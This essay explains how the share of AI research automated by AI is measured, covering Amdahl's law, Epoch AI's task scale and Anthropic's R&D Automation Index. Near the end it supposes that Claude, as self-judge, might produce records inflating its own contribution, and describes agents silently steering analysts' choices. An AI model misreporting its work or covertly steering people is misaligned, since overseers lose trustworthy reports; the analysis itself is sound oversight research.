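# Measuring how much of AI research and development is already automated

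## What AI research and development involves, and what it means to automate it

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, from choosing an idea to running experiments and interpreting the results. It includes research on making the systems safe. The companies that build the most capable systems now use them to do a growing share of this work, and some publish figures for that share. The figures differ widely, even within one company.

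As of May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In September the company estimated, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI led 26% of its R&D work and did none of it fully autonomously. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the company for eleven weeks between August and October and estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. These figures do not conflict because they measure different things: how much code AI writes, how much research it leads, how much it does without people, and how fast the models improve. These measures differ so much because of what the work consists of.

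### One project from idea to decision

A language model such as Claude is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Training sets those numbers. A program gives the model examples or tasks, measures how far its output falls short, changes the numbers slightly to reduce the shortfall, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Training a model and using it both require processing capacity, called compute. Compute is expensive, and no company has enough of it to try every idea.

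Suppose a researcher at such a company suspects that a model would learn mathematics better if its training data contained fewer near-copies of the same problem. This idea competes with many others for the researcher's time and the company's compute, so part of the job is choosing which ones to test.

The researcher then designs an experiment that trains two small models, one on the original data and one on the thinned-out data. The model trained on the original data is the baseline that the new method has to beat. To make the comparison fair, the researcher gives both models the same amount of compute and tunes them with equal care. Otherwise, the new method might win only because more work went into it.

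Somebody then has to write the program that finds the near-copies, fix its bugs and prepare the data. Agents now do much of this work. They are AI models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a code editor or a terminal, so they can run the code they write and correct it when it fails. AI also helps with the data. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes an employee of a leading AI company who used internal AI tools to make around a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built alone.

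Starting a training run can be as simple as launching a program. In a large run, researchers also have to divide the work efficiently among many machines and watch for signs of failure, often relying on rules of thumb and stepping in while the run is under way (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring AI R&D Automation*). Failures can have obscure causes. Anthropic reports that a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation, and in about two hours it traced the crashes to a single debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that the same work would take a person two to three days.

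Once both models are trained, the researcher compares them on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark, a model receives the code of a real project and a real bug report, and its fix counts if it passes the project's own tests. For the mathematics project, a set of problems with known answers would be enough. Where answers are harder to check, researchers often have another language model grade them. If the model trained on the thinned-out data scores higher, the researcher still has to work out why. The difference may be luck, or thinning may also have removed some badly written problems, which would be a different finding from the one the researcher was looking for.

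The last step is deciding whether to scale the idea up or drop it. Scaling up means repeating the experiment on a larger model with far more compute, and perhaps building the change into the company's next main model. This is risky because gains on small models do not always carry over to larger ones. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people at the company still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

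Researchers who study automation divide this sequence in slightly different ways. Chan and colleagues use four stages (choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them, analysing results), adapted from Owen's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), and include coding and data work in the design stage. Toner and colleagues start from the two main jobs at AI companies. Research scientists form hypotheses, plan experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate compute, while research engineers write the code, keep experiments running and make them cheaper. The same people often do both jobs. A small interview study that Toner and colleagues cite adds two activities, reading other people's work and communicating one's own.

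Researchers agree less about where AI R&D ends. Toner and colleagues define it as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, including the design and manufacture of better chips to the extent that these improve AI. Chan and colleagues count safety and security research, which the first definition covers only when it makes systems more capable. Nobody in this literature treats raising money, hiring or managing office space as core R&D, though building models depends on them. The percentage of AI R&D that is automated depends on the definition used, because each definition gives a different total.

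### Capability, use and effect

"How much of AI research and development has AI automated?" can be a question about at least three things: capability (what AI can do in tests), use (what AI does in a company's daily work), and effect (how much faster AI progress becomes as a result). The answer can be high for one and low for another.

Capability is the easiest to measure, because anyone with access to a model can run the same benchmark and check the score. Benchmarks also give early notice, since a model has to be able to do a task before people can rely on it for that task. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun them to reproduce the paper's results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were so close to perfect that the test could no longer be used to distinguish between good models.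 This is real progress on a tedious part of research, but somebody else had chosen the paper, gathered the files and defined success. Toner and colleagues call tasks without these conveniences "messy". Such tasks have vague instructions, depend heavily on context or on other people, and have no easy measure of success. Benchmarks contain very few of them because clean tasks are easier to write and score. At the start of 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for coming up with research ideas or setting a research direction.

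Use of AI can lag well behind its capability. In March 2026, the news site The Decoder reported on a comparison by Anthropic that covered computer and mathematical occupations, of which AI research is only a small part. Language models could in theory speed up an estimated 94% of the tasks in those occupations, while actual use of Claude covered 33%. This is only weak evidence of a gap, because the 94% is a judgement about potential that may be wrong, and the 33% leaves out use of other companies' models. The gap is probably narrower inside AI companies, where researchers know the models' strengths and weaknesses at first hand and the teams that build the models naturally try them on their own work. Outsiders can seldom check, because the companies own the records that would show who delegated what and how often a person had to step in.

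Effect is the hardest to establish, and it does not follow from use. Say the mathematics project takes ten weeks, four of which go into writing and debugging code. An agent that did all the coding instantly would cut the project to six weeks. AI would have written 100% of the code, but the project would have gone only about 1.7 times as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process speeds up the whole only as far as the remaining parts allow. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code became a new bottleneck as Claude produced more of it.

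The same caution applies to claims about faster researchers. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of research labour as help worth as much to a company as having its employees run five times faster. It adds that research progress need not become five times faster, since labour is only one input. Experiments still take compute and time. OpenAI reports that its researchers contribute code faster and run more experiments, but it also expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind those measures. When progress does speed up, something other than AI may have contributed, such as a larger staff or more chips.

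### Assisting a person and taking over the person's part

Automating a job ordinarily means having a machine do it in place of a person, but much of the writing on AI R&D uses the word more loosely. Toner and colleagues define it as "any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI R&D". They deliberately draw no clean line between helping researchers and replacing them, because the two are mixed together in practice. Chan and colleagues include everything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that carry out the whole research process. Anthropic, in its studies of how people use Claude, does draw a line between "augmentation", where a user works through a task with the model, and "automation", where the user hands the task over and gets it back finished with little exchange in between.

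In the mathematics project, a researcher might ask a model to explain an error message and then repair the program themselves, in which case the model has assisted them. If they instead hand over the error and look only at the repaired program, the model has replaced them in that task, but they still chose the project and will judge its outcome. So AI can replace a person in one task while only assisting them in the project as a whole.

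In a study that Anthropic published in April 2026, a group of Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, while the agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. They worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of compute. Success meant closing the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of that gap in roughly a week, and the agents closed 97%. The result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

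Whether AI assists with a task or takes it over affects how fast research can go. A researcher with an assistant still has to be present, so the working day limits what the pair can do. When AI takes over a task, many copies can work on it in parallel, day and night, as long as there is compute to run them. The difference also affects control, because people who no longer do a task may stop noticing when it goes wrong. According to Globaia's summary of METR's account, Anthropic's faster pace in late 2026 came mainly from AI that helps researchers, and AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. OpenAI describes a similar stage. It says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

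The shift from AI helping people with a task to AI replacing them is gradual, so a yes-or-no rating for each task loses a good deal of information. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore split AI research and development into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5.

### Who needs the answer, and what evidence there is

Forecasters want to measure how much of AI research and development is automated because AI that speeds up this work could help build better AI, which could speed it up further. *When AI Builds AI* is based on a closed workshop about this prospect, held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research organisation at Georgetown University, with people from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. The participants agreed that AI companies were already using their best models to build better ones, but disagreed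 about where this leads. Each improvement might speed up the next until progress becomes explosive, or the gains might shrink until progress stalls, even as AI does more and more of the work. Tasks that AI cannot do might limit overall progress to a human pace. Or research might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, keeping them central however much AI takes over.

Companies need to know how much of AI research is automated because some of their own safety rules call for stronger safeguards once AI can do enough of it. People can disagree about whether a model has reached such a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

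For governments and the public, the concern is that automation could weaken oversight. Toner and colleagues say that people would understand less about how new systems are developed and would have less time to react to what those systems can do. Chan and colleagues list decisions that depend on facts about automation, including what companies should have to report and whether the law should require a minimum of human involvement in AI R&D.

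In CSET's January 2026 report on the workshop, Toner and colleagues judged the existing data, including benchmarks, "insufficient" for measuring, understanding or forecasting the automation of AI R&D. They wrote that knowledge of what happens inside the companies was "almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases of information". The first transparency laws for advanced AI had passed, but they did not focus on such automation.

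Workshop participants thought more data would help but might not settle the argument about how fast AI will progress. When a model fumbles with a mouse and keyboard, people who expect slow progress see a basic lack of general intelligence, while people who expect fast progress see poor software around the model that engineers will soon fix. When AI takes over a larger share of tasks, the second group expects the rest to follow, and the first replies that the easy tasks went first. How much AI does today is easier to establish, and the main obstacle there is access.

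Access has improved since. Anthropic and OpenAI both published internal measurements in September 2026, and OpenAI released more in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The companies still chose what to measure and what to disclose. METR's stay at Anthropic gave outsiders more access, letting them examine internal data and interview staff. But Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did this to withhold details that could speed up other developers. Readers outside the company can therefore see METR's conclusions but only part of the evidence for them.

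## Choosing what the percentage counts

An automation share is the amount of work AI did divided by all the work of that kind. Whoever publishes the figure chooses the unit, which may be tasks, hours, lines of code, money or progress. Even an evaluator with full access to a company's records has to make this choice before calculating a percentage.

Suppose a project used to take one researcher 100 hours: 10 for choosing ideas, 45 for coding, 20 for running experiments, 15 for analysing the results and 10 for communicating them. With AI, the researcher spends 9 hours on coding, 10 on running experiments and as long as before on everything else, so the project now takes 54 hours. AI writes 90% of the lines of code. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) defines leading a task as completing most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. AI leads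 the coding in this sense. It helps run experiments but doesn't lead that work, and it does no task entirely alone.

### Six percentages from one project

| What the figure counts | Numerator | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with no human involved | 0 tasks | 5 tasks | 0% |
| AI-led work, by human hours now | 9 hours | 54 hours | 17% |
| AI-led work, by number of tasks | 1 task | 5 tasks | 20% |
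| AI-led work, by human hours before AI | 45 hours | 100 hours | 45% |
| Human hours saved | 46 hours | 100 hours | 46% |
| Code | Lines AI wrote | All lines | 90% |

All six figures are correct, but even the three that measure what AI "leads" range from 17% to 45%. A headline such as *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the 26% is a percentage of.

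Counting tasks is simple, but the result depends on how finely the work is divided. If the list had separate entries for writing, debugging, testing and documenting code, AI would lead four tasks out of eight, or 50%, even though the project hadn't changed. Epoch AI splits a task when AI would plausibly take over its parts at very different times. This makes the division less arbitrary, but it requires guessing when AI will take over each part.

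Weighting tasks by the hours they took before AI avoids this problem, since four entries for coding still add up to 45 hours. But it treats an hour spent choosing an idea as equal to an hour spent debugging, and the eight researchers in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described ideas and planning as vital but quick. Their estimates of hours also varied widely. The interviewer asked what would happen if AI could replace one component of a language model with a different version, then retrain and test the result. One researcher, who had spent at least a month on such variants, said this would automate 60% of their time. Another expected it to save "hours or days in a multi-month project". A company that wants a figure based on hours needs records from many projects, because one person's recollection may describe an unusual project.

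The figures for old hours and hours saved are almost equal here, but only by coincidence. The 45% includes all the original coding time, even though the researcher still spends 9 hours on coding, and it leaves out the 10 hours saved in running experiments. Calculating hours saved also requires an estimate of how long people would have taken without AI, and sometimes they would never have done the work. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened, so adding four years to the hours saved would credit AI with replacing human work that nobody was going to do.

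A percentage of code leaves out the other four tasks, and it also depends on which lines are counted. Anthropic's figure of more than 80% covers lines merged into production, while its leaders' public estimate of 90% or more also includes scripts and experimental code. Some of the lines not credited to Claude were generated by other software. If Claude wrote 800 of 1,000 lines, other software generated 100 and people wrote 100, Claude's share would be 80% of all the lines but 89% of those written by either Claude or a person.

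### Spending and progress

Chan and colleagues propose a measure based on money, the capital share of AI R&D spending:

capital share = compute costs for R&D ÷ total R&D spending × 100

The capital share here is compute's share of total spending, including wages. If AI takes over work that people used to do, money should move from salaries to compute. Suppose the researcher costs $150 an hour and the experiments use $10,000 of compute. Before AI, 100 hours of labour cost $15,000, and the capital share was 40%. With AI, 54 hours of labour cost $8,100. If running the AI adds $900 of compute, the capital share rises to 57%.

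But a researcher who used no AI and doubled the compute for the experiments would also arrive at 57%. Chan and colleagues point out this ambiguity and add that chip prices and waste can change the figure. They suggest combining the figure with a breakdown of the company's compute use, which would separate the cost of running AI models from the cost of training them.

Calculating AI's contribution to progress means comparing what happened with what would have happened without AI. METR attempted this at Anthropic and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the company's current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The 80% is a share of the increase in pace. If models now improve twice as fast as before, the increase is half of the present pace, so AI assistance accounts for 40% of the present pace, leaving aside any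 AI help that the earlier pace already included. Neither percentage is the share of the work that AI does.

### Amdahl's law

The 100-hour project also shows how a percentage of work relates to a gain in speed. Amdahl's law is named after Gene Amdahl, who argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that computer designers expected too much from machines with many processors. About 40% of the instructions in ordinary use managed data, and the computer had to carry these out one after another. Amdahl thought designers might halve this portion but would almost certainly not cut it by two-thirds. However many processors shared the remaining work, the machine could run only about five to seven times as fast.

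Amdahl made the argument in words. As a formula, it is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + …)

Each f is the fraction of the original time that one part took, and each s is the number of times faster that part has become. In the example, coding took 0.45 of the time and is now 5 times faster, running experiments took 0.20 and is twice as fast, and the remaining 0.35 has not changed:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.45/5 + 0.20/2 + 0.35/1) = 1 ÷ (0.09 + 0.10 + 0.35) = 1 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 1.85

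If coding and running experiments took no time, only the 0.35 would remain, and the speed-up would be 1 ÷ 0.35, or about 2.86. This is the most the project can gain from improving those two tasks. The teaching notes *Moore's Law* give the general limit as 1/(1 − P), where P is the proportion of the work that more processors can speed up. Here P is 0.65.

Frederick Brooks, in *No Silver Bullet* (1986), applied the same arithmetic to programming. He separated deciding what a program should do from expressing it in code. He argued that eliminating the second kind of work would raise productivity tenfold only if it had made up more than nine-tenths of the effort. Even if coding and running experiments took no time, the example project would go ten times as fast only if ideas, analysis and communication shrank from 35 hours to 10.

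The limit 1/(1 − P) also means that the same rise in the percentage matters more when the percentage is already high. If AI removed 90 of the original 100 hours, the project would go 10 times as fast, and removing 5 more would make it 20 times as fast. Chan and colleagues likewise warn that research could be largely automated but still held back by one human activity, such as setting the direction, and that automating this activity could speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the figures.

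The calculation assumes that one person does the steps in order and that the project stays the same. In practice, people choose different projects when coding takes less time. Suppose the researcher now tries twice as many variants of each idea, which doubles the coding and the experiments but leaves the other tasks unchanged. This larger project would once have taken 165 hours and now takes 73, a speed-up of 2.26. The researcher may not learn 2.26 times as much per hour, though, because the extra variants may be less promising. Compute is a further limit in models that include it as a separate input.

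### Why automated work disappears from a time sheet

In the example, the share of AI-led work by current hours is 17%. If a better agent needs only one hour of supervision for the same coding, the project takes 46 hours and the share drops to 1/46, about 2%. If the agent needs no supervision, the share is zero. The share by old hours is 45% in all three cases.

The figure falls because a time sheet records human time, which automation removes. Ideas, analysis and communication, which AI has not touched, still take 35 hours, but their share of the researcher's time has risen from 35% to 65%. A manager who saw only the new time sheet might conclude that AI could not do most of the job. Anthropic describes a possible division of labour in which setting direction is a "single-digit fraction of work" but takes up most of people's time.

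Time records can still be useful if they have the right categories. Chan and colleagues propose software that would distinguish ordinary research activities, such as writing code, from activities such as instructing AI and checking its output. They would regard a shift from the first group to the second as strong evidence of automation. The 9 hours of coding in the example might then appear as 9 hours of checking AI output. Surveys have a similar weakness to time sheets, because researchers may not report a gain on a task they no longer consider part of their job.

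### The "automatic programming" of the 1950s

Programmers have stopped counting automated work before. Until IBM released Fortran for its 704 computer in 1957, programmers mostly wrote in a notation close to the machine's own instructions. Fortran let them write something like ordinary algebra, which a translator program turned into machine instructions, about seven for each statement. People called this "automatic programming".

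John Backus, who managed programming research at IBM, reported in *Automatic Programming* (1958) that Fortran was thought to produce over half the instructions for about sixty computer installations. That would be an automation share of more than 50% if counted the way companies now count AI-written code. Records from one contract programming firm showed that each working instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as before. Since programming and debugging usually made up between half and three-quarters of the cost of solving a problem, Amdahl's law implies that the cost of the whole job fell by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.3.

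Programmers then came to regard writing Fortran as programming and stopped counting the work the translator did. In 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas remarked that "automatic programming" had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than programmers had at the time. In the 1940s, he noted, the term had referred to software that punched the right holes in a paper tape. Brooks quotes a similar observation by Parnas that people stop thinking of a program as AI once they understand how it solves a problem. Brooks also reports that most observers credited higher-level languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity. Measured by hours saved, a fivefold gain is 80% automation, but programming remained a full-time job because people wrote bigger programs.

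### What belongs in the total

Whether to count an automated step depends on whether people did it at the starting date of the comparison and whether an AI system does it now.

For any recent starting date, the percentage should exclude compiler output. Compilers generate nearly all machine instructions, but no AI researcher was writing those by hand in 2020, and an ordinary compiler is not an AI system. Including compiler output would push the share of code counted as automated close to 100% before anyone had used a language model.

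Hyperparameter tuning is less clear-cut. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before training, such as how much the model's numbers change at each step. Researchers have long used simple search programs to try many combinations. A search program that was already in use at the starting date is part of the old way of working. But if an agent now decides which settings to try, starts the runs and interprets the results, the hours a person used to spend on that work belong in the numerator.

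Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has generated, distorts the percentage because a model can write more examples in a day than a team could in years. AI would seem to do almost all of the research if the percentage counted words, while counting the time people would have needed would add years of labour that no company would have paid for. It makes more sense to count the data work that people did before and report the extra volume separately.

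### Fixed and updated totals

The percentage automated can be calculated from either a fixed total, which keeps the tasks and hours of a base year, or an updated total, which describes the job as it is now. The two percentages can move in opposite directions.

Suppose that a year later AI does all the coding in the example project without supervision, and the researcher has a new 6-hour task, checking the agents' logs. The other hours are unchanged, so the project takes 51 hours. On the original list of tasks, AI still leads one in five, and the share with no human involved has risen from 0% to 20%. A new list of what the researcher does leaves out coding and adds checking logs. AI leads none of the five tasks on the new list, so the AI-led share has fallen from 20% to 0% in a year when AI took over more of the work.

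A fixed total is therefore better for measuring change over time. It also provides the original hours needed for Amdahl's law, although the new speed-up must include the 6 hours of checking logs (100/51, or about 1.96). But a fixed list of tasks goes out of date. Epoch AI gives the example of writing a memo to summarise findings, a task that might disappear if AI systems share results in some other way. If AI systems did research very differently from people, a list of human tasks would miss most of their work. The automated share of an old list could even reach 100% while people were still busy with work that did not exist in the base year.

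An updated total is better for deciding whom to hire, what to train them in and how much human attention to put into checking AI's work. It is poor for tracking the trend, because the percentage could stay at 20% either because AI has made no progress or because people keep dropping automated tasks from the list and adding new ones. A company that revises its list can rate the same year on both the old and new versions. The difference between the two results is the effect of the revision, which the company can then separate from any change in what AI does.

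## Listing the tasks and rating how far each is automated

Any total, fixed or updated, needs a list of the tasks that make up the work. For most occupations, O*NET already provides one. This US database describes about 1,000 jobs and the tasks and skills they require, and it is economists' standard tool for tracking automation.

Economists typically rate how well a technology could do each task, then combine the ratings for each occupation. By adding employment figures, they can estimate how many American workers have jobs that language models might heavily affect, or how much AI might add to economic growth. The method assumes that technology takes over tasks rather than whole occupations, so part of a job can change completely while the rest stays the same. The method has a mixed record. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), the full report on the interviews with eight researchers, reviews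 earlier attempts to predict automation by rating tasks or matching them to patents. Across the whole economy, these predictions explained perhaps 1% to 10% of the changes in hiring and wages.

O*NET is less useful for AI research because its descriptions are too broad. The closest occupation, "Computer and Information Research Scientists", has 15 tasks, including "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". In the project on near-copies of mathematics problems, that phrase would cover choosing the idea, writing the filter, tracing a crash and explaining the result. AI might write nearly all of the filter and contribute nothing to the idea, yet the task would get a single rating. Epoch AI doesn't blame O*NET's designers, who set out to map the whole US economy before language models existed.

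### Where researchers' time goes

One way to get a more detailed list of tasks is to ask researchers what they do all day. Four of the people Owen interviewed had worked on large language models at leading companies or on major open-source models. The others studied topics such as new model designs, improvements to models after training, and how models work internally.

All eight participants described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and for most of them it was a core part of the job. One expected to need about five rounds of debugging for a fairly complex training method. Seven mentioned studying other people's work, and six stressed communication, mostly informal talk within a project. The effort spent running experiments varied widely. One participant painstakingly kept a spreadsheet of training jobs, while those with small experiments barely mentioned running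 them as a task. A task list that suits one team may therefore be a poor fit for another team at the same company.

The interviews also show why the boundaries between tasks are hard to draw. A researcher building a prototype may get a strange result, form a hypothesis about the cause and run a small experiment to test it, so a single coding task can contain a small research project. Whoever compiles the list has to decide whether to count that time as building or as analysis.

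Tasks also depend on one another. One participant doubted that research could gain much from automating coding, because people who write the code themselves see every decision that went into it, which helps when something goes wrong later. If that is right, handing the coding to AI could make the analysis harder, and rating each task separately would not show this effect.

In 2024 all eight expected automation over the next five years to centre on coding and debugging. The two most optimistic predicted that within those five years agents would turn plain-language descriptions into working experiments. By 2026 agents were already doing much of this, and in Anthropic's study of weak supervisors they also proposed the hypotheses.

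### Epoch AI's list and its scale

Epoch AI's list, published in June 2026, has six categories that follow the course of a project: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Choosing to study near-copies would come under "decide", planning the comparison of two small models under "design", and writing the filter under "build". The list states the inputs and outputs of each category. For example, "run" can start with a benchmark and its supporting software and end with a set of results.

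The categories divide into subcategories, which together contain more than sixty tasks. "Run" has three subcategories: monitoring training and test runs, keeping large clusters of machines healthy, and keeping the models that customers use stable. Many people would call the last one operations work rather than research. Including it makes the automation share depend partly on how well AI keeps a commercial service running.

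Epoch AI considered organising the list by stage of model development instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would have appeared under several stages. It split up tasks that AI would probably take over one part at a time. It also made finer divisions in work that calls for "taste", such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do it. These finer divisions help with tracking the disputed work, but in a simple count of tasks they give it more weight than its hours would, so the automated share comes out lower if AI is weak at it.

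Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5:

| Level | What AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing useful | All of the task |
| 1, marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3, collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
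| 4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects and approves |
| 5, autonomous | The task from end to end | Little or nothing |

The scale combines how much of the work AI does with who makes the decisions. Usually these rise together, but an agent can write every line of a program while a person dictates each design choice. Level 3 seems right for that case, even though AI wrote all the code. The levels are also only ranked, and the step from 3 to 4 may differ in size from the step from 1 to 2, so an average of 3.2 has no clear meaning.

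Epoch AI's researchers compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, then rated the tasks using their own estimates of what current AI does. They call the ratings "quite subjective" and invite people in the field to correct both the ratings and the list. They also say that someone would need to work out which tasks matter most before using the ratings to predict a sharp acceleration, since a few unautomated tasks might turn out to be essential or unnecessary. A shared list still gives companies a common vocabulary, and OpenAI has since used this one to sort the activity of its agents.

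Epoch AI has also tried replacing judgement with tests. Hong, Burnham and Bye (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and held the results to the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. This is better evidence of capability than an informed guess, but it doesn't translate directly into an automation level. A plan that meets two-thirds of the requirements might need ten minutes of correction or have a flaw that forces somebody to start again. The tests also take more work to run than most benchmarks, so it is harder to cover every task in a large company this way.

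### The Anthropic R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic published a rating of its own work, the R&D Automation Index. It uses levels AL0 to AL5, which correspond to Epoch AI's 0 to 5, but the tasks come from company records. Anthropic produced the figures in four steps:

1. It sampled about 15,000 tasks from records of work done in July 2026.
2. It grouped them into a tree with 542 nodes. Of these, 378 are the finest divisions, and the other 164 are broader headings above them.
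3. Claude researched how the company carries out the work in each node.
4. A separate Claude, acting as judge, gave the work an automation level.

The judge rated 26% of the work in August at AL4 or above, up from under 1% in February. It rated over 90% of the August work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5. That leaves more than 64% at exactly AL3, so in the typical task at Anthropic in August, Claude did large parts of the work while a person directed it closely.

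Anthropic published the index days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for leading AI companies to slow down together. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that one worry behind the measurements is that AI will shift from collaborating to leading and will make more consequential decisions, such as which direction research should take. The line between AL3 and AL4 is meant to mark that shift.

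The meaning of the 26% depends on how the tasks are weighted. If each of the 378 finest nodes counts equally, Claude leads about 98 of them, and a rare task counts as much as one that people do every hour. If each node is weighted by its number of sampled records, which averages about 40, frequent tasks count most, even short ones. Weighting by hours could give a different figure. Choosing a research direction takes little time and may leave few records, so weighting by records or hours would make it count for very little, however important it is.

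### Splitting a task changes the share

In the 100-hour example project, splitting the coding into four entries raised the AI-led share from 20% to 50%. Splitting it into ten would raise the share to 71% (10 of 14), while splitting the analysis into ten instead would lower it to 7% (1 of 14).

Splitting a task into several entries does not increase its influence on the overall result if the new entries together carry the weight of the one they replaced. If all entries have equal weight, the result depends on how evenly the list is divided, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

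Anthropic can reasonably reply that its divisions come from grouping thousands of records, which leaves less room for someone to split the tasks in a way that flatters the result. More importantly, uneven splitting has too small an effect to explain the change since February. Suppose all nodes have equal weight and the grouping divided AI-led work twice as finely as the rest. Merging the 98 AI-led nodes into 49 would leave 49 out of 329, or 15%. If the grouping had instead divided the rest twice as finely, merging the other 280 nodes into 140 would raise the AI-led share to 41%. The current share is therefore uncertain by a wide margin, but February's share of under 1% would be at most three of the 378 nodes, and a modest regrouping could not raise that to 98.

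Anthropic could also use the tree to recalculate the share from broader headings. If the result stayed close to 26%, how finely the tasks are divided would matter little.

### Many tasks can cross a line together

The percentage of work at or above AL4 doesn't distinguish tasks that fall just short of that level from tasks in which AI does almost nothing. In August, well over half the work was at AL3. If a new model were slightly more reliable, people might stop directing it closely across many similar tasks in the same month. Moving half of the AL3 work up one level would raise the share at or above AL4 from 26% to about 58%, even though the model might have improved only slightly. A slightly more lenient judge would have the same effect.

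This makes the trend hard to extend. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI forecasts quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), extrapolated Anthropic's data and found Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. The result depends heavily on the assumed curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches about 51% in February 2027 and 100% early in 2028. If the share kept multiplying at the same rate, it would reach 100% in November 2026. There is no particular reason to prefer either curve, and the share may rise quickly while the large group of AL3 tasks passes the threshold, then more slowly when only the difficult tasks remain.

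Even with 100% at AL4, people would still supervise and approve everything. Full automation means AL5, and the AL5 figure was zero in August, which gives no trend to extrapolate. Anthropic also expects its figures to change if companies agree to coordinate the pace of development, so any extrapolation assumes they won't.

The sharp line is useful because it marks the point where a person stops making the decisions and starts approving them. That changes how people oversee the work, even if the technical improvement that caused it was small. Giving several thresholds together also helps, because the 90% and the 0% show where most of the work lies. The best remedy would be to report the full distribution across all six levels each month, so that readers could see a large group of tasks approaching the line before it crossed.

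### Claude rating Claude

The judge is a separate copy of Claude, but it comes from the same family as the system whose work it rates, so both may overlook the same things. If Claude tends to miss the small corrections people make while working with it, the copy that researches a task may leave them out and the judge may not notice the omission. The rating would then be too high, and running the judge again would repeat the error.

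There are still practical reasons to use a model. Staff would need a great deal of time to rate hundreds of kinds of work from thousands of records, and different teams would apply the scale differently. A model can apply the same instructions to everything. If its ratings are equally lenient each month, the trend is still informative even when the level is wrong.

February's low AL4 share is some evidence against a very lenient judge. Suppose half the work that month was truly at AL3. If the judge had wrongly rated one in ten of those tasks AL4, the AL4 share would have been at least 5%. A share under 1% would mean that it wrongly rated fewer than one in fifty of them AL4. This argument fails if most of the work was below AL3 in February, or if Claude has since become better at producing records that make its own contribution look larger.

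Outside checks would be more convincing. Park's Korean-language account of the index, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), says that outsiders would need a common method across companies and a check of the judge by a third party or another company's model to verify it. Another company's model would be less likely to favour Claude, though models trained on similar text may still make similar mistakes. Anthropic also held a workshop at which outside experts looked for weaknesses in the proposed measurements.

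Another option is to ask the people who did the work, but their answers can also be unreliable. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, concluded that a staff survey about model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and granularity, and noted from its own research that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

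People may also misjudge who made the decisions, and much of the difference between AL3 and AL4 is who makes them. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) tested this with 50 professional analysts. Each used a Claude agent to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and made five decisions, such as whether to measure the harvest per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Both options were defensible in every decision, and the researchers randomly chose which one the agent would favour, without telling the analysts. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time.

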